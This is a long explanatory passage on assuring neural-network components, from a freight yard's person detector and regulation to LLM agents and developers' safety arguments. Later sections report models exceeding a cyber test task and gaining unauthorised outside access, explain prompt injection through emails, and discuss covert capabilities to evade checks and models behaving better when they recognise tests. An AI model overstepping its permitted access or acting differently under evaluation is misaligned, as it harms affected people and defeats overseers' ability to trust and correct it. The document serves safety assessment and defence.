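The Royal Air Force's Nimrod is the standard example. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel igniting on a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case's writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left many hazards open or unclassified.

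Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was a bad safety case, and that other approaches are also open to bias. Someone checking a system against the clauses of a standard can also assume that it is safe, and has less need to write down why. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risk, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* requires writers to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. The "remaining doubt" column in the yard's table is a simple version of this.

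These replies are reasonable, but a developer who searches for defeaters still has a motive to find only the ones that are easy to answer. An independent assessor who can reject the case is a stronger protection, especially if the assessor's pay doesn't depend on the verdict.

Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into an overall confidence in the safety case. Graydon and Holloway reviewed these proposals for NASA in 2017 and found little evidence that they could be trusted. They also showed that the formulas can give implausible results. One problem is that a formula can only combine doubts that somebody has written down. The yard's calculation has the same weakness, because the figure of 21 per million leaves out any cause that nobody listed.

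## Deciding on release and checking afterwards

Someone other than the maker has to judge a safety case, and who does this depends on the product. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. American makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Aviation authorities approve designs before they fly, and the FDA reviews most AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. The yard is private land, so its owner may have to hire an assessor.

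Regulators and standards can demand a number (such as a maximum failure rate), a process (such as an audited way of working) or an argument (such as a safety case). The main rules that bear on learned components differ a good deal:

| Rules | Number | Process or argument | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | No fixed failure rate | Both | Mainly through a separate rule, UN Regulation 155 |
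| EU approval of driverless vehicles | An indicative death rate | Both, plus tests | Unauthorised access |
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault | The developer chooses | Process | Excluded |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | The developer chooses | Both | Mainly through a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 |
| European and US aviation (EASA and FAA) | For the aircraft's functions, not for a network | Mostly process | Electronic interference, plus attacks on learning in EASA's guidance |
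| US medical devices (FDA) | No general failure rate | Test results, judged case by case | Yes, for connected devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The maker declares its accuracy, with no set minimum | Mostly process | Yes, by name |

None of them sets a maximum failure probability for a learned component itself.

### Road vehicles

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving on June 24, 2026. One text is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and the other also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither is in force yet. The first became draft Regulation 185, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.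 Countries that signed up to the second must each take it through their own rulemaking, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons in writing.

Both texts rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes how authorities would judge whether the maker's tests and simulations are suitable, and could demand demonstrations, audits or more testing. This approach suits learned components, because no fixed list of tests could cover them and makers would train their networks to pass the listed tests. But it puts a heavy burden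 on the assessor, who has no failed test to cite when rejecting a weak argument.

The EU's existing rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), is more specific. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. The yard's fleet runs 200,000 hours a year, so this would allow

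$$10^{-7} \times 200{,}000 = 0.02$$

deaths a year, or one in 50 years. The owner's target of one missed person in 100 years is stricter, even if every miss were fatal. To demonstrate the EU figure directly at 95 percent confidence, the fleet would need 30 million hours without a death, which is 150 years of work. Makers therefore have to support even this number mostly by argument.

The regulation also contains requirements that an authority can test in an afternoon. For example, at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. Passing a few such tests shows that the function can work, but not how often it fails.

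For security, the regulation requires protection from unauthorised access in line with UN Regulation 155. An attacker can put an adversarial patch on a worker's vest without access to the vehicle, so a manufacturer could meet this requirement without testing any such patches.

Two voluntary standards cover the engineering in more detail. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera misses a person in glare. Developers look for dangerous situations, known and unknown, and keep reducing them until they meet targets they set themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to learned components, including their data and training, and requires an argument that the component is safe enough.

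### Aircraft, medical devices and the AI Act

Aviation authorities limit failure rates by severity, down to $10^{-9}$ per hour for catastrophic failures. For software, they rely on a development process that traces code to written requirements, but engineers cannot trace a network's weights this way. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, replaces this tracing with "learning assurance", a set of checks on data, training and the trained model. It also asks applicants to identify security threats specific to machine learning. In its roadmap of the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes components whose weights stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and proposes starting with lower-risk applications.

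Most makers of medical devices reach the US market by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so the accuracy they need depends on the device chosen for comparison. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers to report results and their uncertainty for separate groups of patients, and lists poisoned data and altered inputs among the threats to consider. US law also requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale.

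Article 15 of the AI Act is the most explicit about manipulation. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names poisoned data and adversarial examples among the attacks that makers must address where appropriate. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act will start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, on August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Cars and aircraft stay under their own laws, and lawmakers are meant to take these requirements into account when they revise those laws.

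The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A maker who follows them is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Until the others do, it is hard to say what "appropriate" robustness means for a person detector, and two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

### Releasing in stages

A regulator who is unsure about a system can let a few people use it under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah is piloting this approach with Nolla Health's software for prescribing acne treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the software prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that,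 physicians check a weekly sample.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors. An error rate of 3 percent would produce 100 clean cases, and one of 0.6 percent would produce 500, with probabilities

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048 \qquad\qquad 0.994^{500} \approx 0.049$$

So at 95 percent confidence, the error rate is below about 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients. If these are in addition to the first 100, the final bound is 0.5 percent.)

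A run with no disagreements is unlikely, though. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations. If they disagree with 4 percent, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement is under 2 percent. Four disagreements in the first 100 cases would give an upper bound on the disagreement rate of about 9 percent, and 20 in 500 would give one just under 6 percent. Setting the number of patients is therefore not enough to make a stage a test. Someone also has to decide beforehand how many disagreements, and how serious, would stop the pilot from moving on.

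Reviewers may also disagree with the software when it has made no harmful error, since two good physicians may prefer different creams. It is worse if they agree with a harmful error. A reviewer who sees the same photograph as the software, along with its recommendation, may overlook the same suspicious mole. Having some reviewers decide before they see the recommendation would help. Even perfect reviewers would probably not encounter a grave error that affects 1 patient in 10,000, because 500 cases would include none about 95 percent of the time.

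The pilot is a reasonable experiment because the stakes are low. It excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and the software can only choose from treatments approved in advance. The same evidence would be far too weak for the yard, where an error rate of 0.6 percent means 60 missed people a year. It is also unsettled who should judge the software. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the software needs FDA review.

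Regulators can also limit the number of machines. The EU has capped registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. The EU removed the limit for automated valet parking in March 2026 (Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026)). A cap limits harm quickly, but with fewer vehicles in use, evidence of their safety accumulates slowly. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 4,000 hours in a year without a death, that record would support an upper bound of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, five times the EU's indicative figure.

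The yard's owner could start with ten vehicles, each with someone aboard who can brake. The vehicles would meet about 2,000 people in a year, so a network that misses 1 person in 1,000 should miss about two. Such a network would have less than a 2 percent chance of missing six or more, so that many misses would suggest that the staged tests had been too easy. The owner would learn this before removing the people who can brake, provided that those people stay alert through months in which almost nothing happens.

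### What to watch in service

With both channels at their targets and 2 percent of their misses shared, the fleet fails to stop for someone about once in five years. That is too rare for the owner to monitor safety by counting collisions. Misses by a single channel are much more useful for monitoring, because they are a hundred times as common and usually harmless. If the scanner stops the vehicle for a person the network missed, the vehicle can record the disagreement, and someone can check the recording.

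Each channel should have about ten such misses a year, or 2.5 a quarter. The owner might investigate whenever a channel has seven or more in a quarter. At the expected rate, a channel would reach seven by chance about once in 70 quarters. If the true rate tripled, the owner would have a 62 percent chance of noticing within one quarter and an 86 percent chance within two.

These records omit any person whom both channels miss. The owner therefore needs other sources, above all an easy way for workers to report a vehicle that came too close. Repeated near misses in the same place or the same weather would suggest a shared cause that the engineers left off their list.

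The owner should also check whether the conditions of use still match the test conditions, such as the share of demands that come at night. Unexplained stops beside the fence could mean that someone is experimenting with the sensors.

The EU regulation requires driverless vehicles to record collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, along with the software version running at the time. But the National Academies found hardly any guidance, in research or in standards, on how to evaluate learned components once they are in operation.

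### What an update leaves standing

The National Academies argue that when a system operates in an open setting, engineers must keep collecting data on new kinds of object and retraining the system to handle them. But each retraining produces a component that nobody has tested.

How much evidence lapses depends on what changed:

| Change in the yard | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
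|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Network test, patch attacks, trials in fog | Scanner and brake tests |
| New camera | The same, with new recordings | Scanner and brake tests |
| Night shifts | Both channel tests, with the new mix | Brake tests, and results for daylight alone |
| Higher speed limit | Brake tests, and both channel tests at the new speed | The review of power supplies |
| New route planner | Proof that it cannot delay the brakes | Both channel tests, if routes and speeds stay the same |

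A retraining that moves only a few weights may still be a major change, since the National Academies warn that small changes to data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. Under the EU regulation, makers and authorities should avoid duplicating tests where possible when a new software version needs its own approval. This is sensible for the scanner, but testing a retrained network does not duplicate an earlier test.

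Some of the old evidence can still count. The new network fails on a demand only if the old one would also have failed, or if the retraining has broken something that worked:

$$P(\text{new fails}) \leq P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{new fails where old succeeded})$$

Suppose the old network passed 3,690 staged meetings, which puts the first term below 1 in 1,000 with 97.5 percent confidence. The owner also has a year of recordings, with about 10,000 encounters in which the old network detected the person. If the new network detects the person in all of them too, the second term is below 0.37 in 1,000 with the same confidence. The total is then below 1.37 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. That bound is slightly above the allowance, but replaying the recordings takes hours instead of the twelve or thirteen days needed for the staged test.

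This works only if the developers kept the recordings out of the training data, and a new camera would make them useless. It also doesn't subtract old mistakes that the retraining fixed, so the true figure is probably better. A full new test is still safest after a large change. For monthly retraining, the owner could use the replay each time and repeat the staged test once or twice a year, as long as the second term covers all the changes since the last full test.

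None of this helps with attacks. The testers made their patches to fool the old network, so it would be no surprise if those patches failed against the new one. The testers have to make new patches for the new network and repeat the 59 attempts.

The FDA lets makers agree on such rules in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan would also suit the yard, mainly because the maker would have to choose the pass mark before seeing the results.

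### When someone publishes a new attack

A new attack can suddenly make a safety claim false, even if the vehicle has not changed. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues published their patterns for attacking stereo cameras in September 2026, every operator of such cameras had reason to reopen its safety case.

Suppose someone publishes a pattern that hides people from detectors like the yard's. The owner has claimed that patches succeed in at most 5 percent of attempts, because 59 attempts with older patches failed. Those failures are no evidence about the new pattern. The testers print it and run a test of ten attempts, and the vehicle fails to stop in four. If the true rate were 5 percent, four or more successes would occur in about one in 1,000 such tests, so the claim is false.

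The owner can then redo the earlier calculation. If attacks may cause at most 0.5 failures per million demands and 40 percent of them succeed, the tolerable frequency of attacks is

$$\frac{0.0000005}{0.4} = 0.00000125$$

per demand, or one attempt in 80 years instead of one in ten. The owner should slow the vehicles or keep people out of the lanes the same day, as Waymo kept its cars away from flood-prone roads, and lift the restriction only after a repaired system has passed new attack tests. Waiting for the tests before restricting anything would leave workers exposed while the testers print patterns.

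UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to watch for new attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, and more often if relevant. A yearly report is fine for trends but too slow for an attack pattern that anyone can download and print, so the safety case should name a person who reads new research and has the power to stop the fleet.

### Questions for an assessor

1. **What counts as a demand, and what counts as a failure?** A maker may report 97 percent accuracy on single images, which gives no probability of missing a person throughout an encounter.
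2. **When did you choose the target?** A target chosen after the tests tends to be one that the system has already met.
3. **Do the test conditions match those of use?** A daytime test can hide a weakness at night. Ask for the results in each condition, and for the number of cases behind each one.
4. **How many of the tests were independent?** Makers sometimes count video frames, or meetings staged on the same evening, as separate tests.
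5. **Which version did you test, and how many others did you try?** The result may belong to last year's software, or to the luckiest of 20 networks.
6. **Who decided what to test?** If one team collected both the training and the test data, both may lack crouching workers. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. If their lists differ widely, something is probably missing.
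7. **What have you checked the simulator against?** Agreement on ordinary driving does not show that it gets the last steps before a collision right.
8. **What may the attacker do, and who designed the attacks?** Some makers offer a certificate against faint changes to pixels as if it covered stickers. Others test a defence only with attacks that its own inventors designed.
9. **What could defeat both channels at once?** If the answer multiplies two small probabilities, ask what supports the assumption of independence. "We have never seen them fail together" is not enough.
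10. **Which assumptions can you not check before release?** There are always some, such as how well a novelty detector will cope with objects nobody thought of. A maker who lists none has not looked.
11. **What would make you stop the fleet, and who can give the order?** A submission that ends on the day of release has no answer. A better one names the measurement, the threshold and the person, and that person does not lose a bonus when the vehicles stand still.

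## General-purpose models in critical uses

The yard's person detector has one task, and everyone agrees that missing a person is a mistake. A *large language model* is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text. People use the same model for many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. An *agent* is a model with access to tools, so it can search files, send messages or operate equipment.

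Suppose the yard's owner wants to use an agent as a dispatcher. It would read work orders and emails from haulage firms, plan the vehicles' trips, and close lanes while people work in them. If it reopened a lane too early, a vehicle could drive towards a mechanic lying under a trailer. As with the detector, the owner would want evidence, at a stated confidence level, that the probability of failure is below a stated limit.

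### Defining a task and a failure

A meeting between a vehicle and a person has an obvious beginning and end, but a demand on the dispatcher could be one email, one decision or one shift, and each choice gives a different failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends choosing a bounded task, such as resolving one customer's billing dispute, with written rules for when it starts, when it ends and how to score it if it is unfinished.

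The inputs are open-ended too, so the same work order can arrive as a table, a forwarded email or a sentence full of spelling mistakes. Zhao cites experiments in which altering the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Engineers could measure probabilistic robustness over rewordings instead of pixel noise, but they would have to show that each rewording keeps the meaning and find out how often people write that way.

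People also disagree about what counts as a failure. If the dispatcher refuses to reopen a lane and calls a supervisor, nobody gets hurt, but a lorry leaves late. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than earlier ones, but declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. People checking the answers missed some of the errors.

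Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers often have a second language model judge them. Zhao notes that such judges can favour longer answers and answers from their own model. Suppose the judge overlooks 30 percent of the dispatcher's failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of its good decisions. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, the judge reports

$$0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 2.4\%$$

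which looks about right. But if the developers cut the true rate tenfold to 0.2 percent, the reported rate falls only to 1.1 percent, and most of the reported failures are false alarms. Running more tests does not help, because the judge makes the same mistakes in all of them.

### Different users, different failure rates

Zhao's main argument is that a language model has no single reliability, because users give it different tasks and have different requirements. In one evaluation, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. Its expected accuracy therefore depends on the operational profile, here the mix of the two kinds of question:

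| Share of questions like the first test | Expected accuracy | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 87.3% | 26% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 4% |
| 10% | 58.8% | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same model. The mixes here are invented, and those in the original evaluation were also illustrative, so none of the results measures reliability for real users.

The evaluation comes from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as different programming languages. It then combines the results from the bottom up:

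$$p_i = \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij} \qquad\qquad p = \sum_i W_i\,p_i$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the share of tasks in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$ that the model gets right, $\Omega_{ij}$ is how often that subdomain comes up within the domain, and $W_i$ is how often the domain comes up overall.

Some subdomains have little test data, so the method lets them borrow from their neighbours. In a simplified version with a fixed starting belief, the estimate for a subdomain with $C$ correct answers in $N$ tasks is

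$$\frac{\mu\nu + C}{\nu + N}$$

where $\mu$ is the typical success rate in the domain and $\nu$ is how many tasks' worth of weight it gets. Suppose the dispatcher handles 95 percent of work orders correctly across languages, this figure counts as 20 tasks, and it gets 8 of 10 Polish orders right. The estimate for Polish is $(19 + 8)/30 = 90$ percent. With 800 right out of 1,000, it would be 80 percent, because the subdomain's own data would outweigh the rest.

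In the full method, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are uncertain too, and the assessor gives ranges instead of exact values for the beliefs behind them. The result is a range of answers, which shows how much the starting beliefs matter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. Their printed range for the estimated chance of heads is 0.31 to 0.38, but the extremes of their stated beliefs give 0.29 to 0.43, so the printed range understates the uncertainty.

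The method assumes that failures in one domain provide no information about another, which is doubtful after an update because an update could damage several abilities at once. It also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. A dispatcher that remembers the morning's orders violates this assumption, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such agents.

For a narrow service, though, it is feasible to gather the familiar evidence. Zhao gives a hypothetical rule that accepts a billing assistant only if the upper 95 percent bound on serious failures is below 2.5 percent of conversations. The assistant has an estimated failure rate of 1.8 percent and an upper bound of 2.9 percent, so it does not pass. About 670 independent conversations with 12 serious failures would give those numbers, and roughly 1,400 with the same share of failures would be enough to pass. A limit of 2.5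 percent may be acceptable for billing but would be far too high for reopening lanes.

### Acting through tools

An agent takes many steps, and one bad step can do harm even if the final answer is right. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.999, all of them succeed with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The true figure could be higher, because an agent can correct its mistakes, or lower, because an uncorrected mistake affects everything the agent does next. Zhao leaves a full method for agents to future research.

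Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes harm caused by a general-purpose model during a cybersecurity test. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, a 95 percent interval for the true rate is about 10 to 36 percent. That rate applies only to this test, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

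Rates in ordinary use are harder to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

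A defensible rate of break-ins by agents requires the number of occasions on which an agent could have broken in and an estimate of how many break-ins the search missed. Without these, it would be wrong to conclude that agents do this once in 120 million tasks. Most of those transcripts probably gave the agent no opportunity to break in, just as most of a yard vehicle's camera images contain nobody to hit. The search also relied on Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

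### Instructions hidden in the material

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who writes an email, web page or document that an agent will read can therefore include instructions that the agent may follow. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Like the sticker on a worker's vest, it attacks the model through its input, but the attacker does not have to be on site and may gain the use of every tool the agent has.

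The earlier certificates do not carry over. They limit how much an attacker may change an image, and there is no comparable limit on wording, since the attacker can write the entire message. Staged attacks still work as evidence, but the claim has to be much stronger. For the sticker, 59 failed attempts supported a success rate of at most 5 percent. An attacker can send 60 emails in a few minutes, and if each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability

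$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

Keeping the risk of a successful attack below 5 percent over 1,000 malicious messages requires each message to have less than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding. To support that limit, testers would need to stage around 60,000 attacks without a success. Software can run that many, but the result covers only the kinds of message the testers thought of.

It is better to limit what a hijacked agent can do. If the dispatcher can only propose reopening a lane, and a supervisor or a simple conventional program has to approve it, the owner no longer needs the language model to resist every malicious message.

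### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general form of this arrangement, *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts, which might look like this in the yard:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. It could contain the lanes, the vehicles' stopping distances, and the rule that a person is in a lane from signing in until signing out.
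2. A **specification** states which effects are acceptable, for instance that no vehicle may enter a lane with a person in it.
3. A **verifier** produces a proof that the specification holds in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability of violating it. Here it could check each schedule before the vehicles follow it.

The verifier checks only the schedule, so the number of weights in the language model does not matter. A schedule from a hijacked agent must pass the same check as any other.

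Critics object that the safety guarantee depends entirely on the world model and the specification. Suppose the dispatcher reopens lanes 5,000 times a year, and in one of every 1,000 reopenings someone who forgot to sign in is still in the lane. The verifier would approve about five reopenings a year with a person in the lane, and all its proofs would be correct. The vehicles' own sensors might save that person, but someone under a trailer is among the hardest people to detect, so the average of 21 joint misses per million demands would not apply.

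Dickson argued in 2024 that the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model physically, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. A specification for a general-purpose assistant would also have to define harm in every subject people ask about.

Defenders of the proposal reply that every engineering calculation depends on a model, and that other people can at least find the mistakes in a written one. The model can also be pessimistic instead of complete, for example by treating a lane as occupied until a supervisor has walked along it. Defenders expect AI to do much of the modelling and proof writing, and the verification tool that Claude helped to write in two months makes this more credible. But a person still has to notice what a model leaves out, as with the crouching workers whom nobody filmed.

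These replies are convincing for the dispatcher, because it affects the yard only through schedules that a program can check. They are much less convincing for an assistant that gives advice, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Also in 2024, Bengio and colleagues considered how to bound the probability of harm when nobody is sure which world model is right. Their predictor assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It should block an action if the action would be too dangerous under any hypothesis that remains plausible.

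A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Call the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ and the data $D$. The data can mislead the predictor about $\tau^*$, but only to a limited extent. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its belief in the true hypothesis never falls below the fraction $\delta$ of what it was at the start:

$$P(\tau^* \mid D) \geq \delta\, P(\tau^*)$$

So if the predictor uses every hypothesis above that threshold, the true one will almost certainly be among them. The highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is then an upper bound on the real probability.

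Suppose the dispatcher wants to reopen a lane, and has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Belief after the evidence | Chance of hitting someone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone has left. | 90% | 0.01% |
| The mechanics are on a break nearby. | 9% | 1% |
| A mechanic is still under a trailer. | 1% | 30% |

The average chance of hitting someone is about 0.4 percent. Let $\delta$ be 5 percent, and assume that the true hypothesis had a prior probability of at least 10 percent. The threshold is then 0.5 percent, so all three hypotheses remain plausible and the bound is 30 percent. The lane should stay closed until someone has looked under the trailers. Such a cautious predictor would also block many harmless actions.

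The main assumption is that the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. If a visiting driver is asleep between two trailers and no hypothesis covers that case, the bound does not hold. The predictor must also calculate its probabilities accurately, but large neural networks can only approximate them.

Both ideas have attracted money and staff. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple designed, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build a trustworthy predictor. But they have not yet changed how the field measures its most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that researchers still have no agreed way to measure how likely more capable AI systems are to work against human control, and that it is hard for anyone to put a confident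 limit on the risk even for the next few months.

### How developers argue that their models are safe

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary safety cases are poorly suited to general-purpose models. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answers to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before. If a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may also change it without notice, which would invalidate the company's tests.

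Developers have nevertheless begun to publish structured arguments, many of them about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of such a model contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight main claims and grades them in words. For example, it rates unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the checks meant to catch them. Several later claims depend on it, because finding no sign of misalignment is reassuring only if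 the models could not have hidden it.

That makes covert capability a possible common cause of failure. Suppose a reader takes the grades to mean a 2 percent chance of severe misalignment and a 10 percent chance that the safeguards fail. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 percent. But suppose the reader also thinks there is a 5 percent chance of strong covert capabilities, which would raise those chances to 20 and 90 percent. The overall chances can still be 2 and 10 percent, but the chance of both is now about 1 percent, five times as high.

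METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

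A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its aims are, so limited capability is a good argument for safety while the limits hold. But the argument has to be made again for every more capable model, and it will eventually fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the same generation of models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

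In May, METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's agreement depended on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

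Language models also undermine an assumption behind all the earlier test calculations, that a component behaves in a test as it does in use. A language model may be able to recognise a test and behave better because of it, whereas a person detector cannot tell that a meeting has been staged. In its March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but warned that this awareness might weaken one part of the argument, the assessment of the model's alignment. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a longer test gives a tighter bound on its failure rate in tests, but not on its failure rate in use.

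None of these arguments contains a defensible probability of catastrophe. "Low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another, and no test data or agreed calculation connects the word to a number. METR's agreement is a useful informed judgement, but it is a degree of belief, not a measured rate. Defensible probabilities exist for narrower claims, such as how often a fixed version of a billing assistant makes a serious error for a known group of customers.

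Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence. How much they can publish depends partly on the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.
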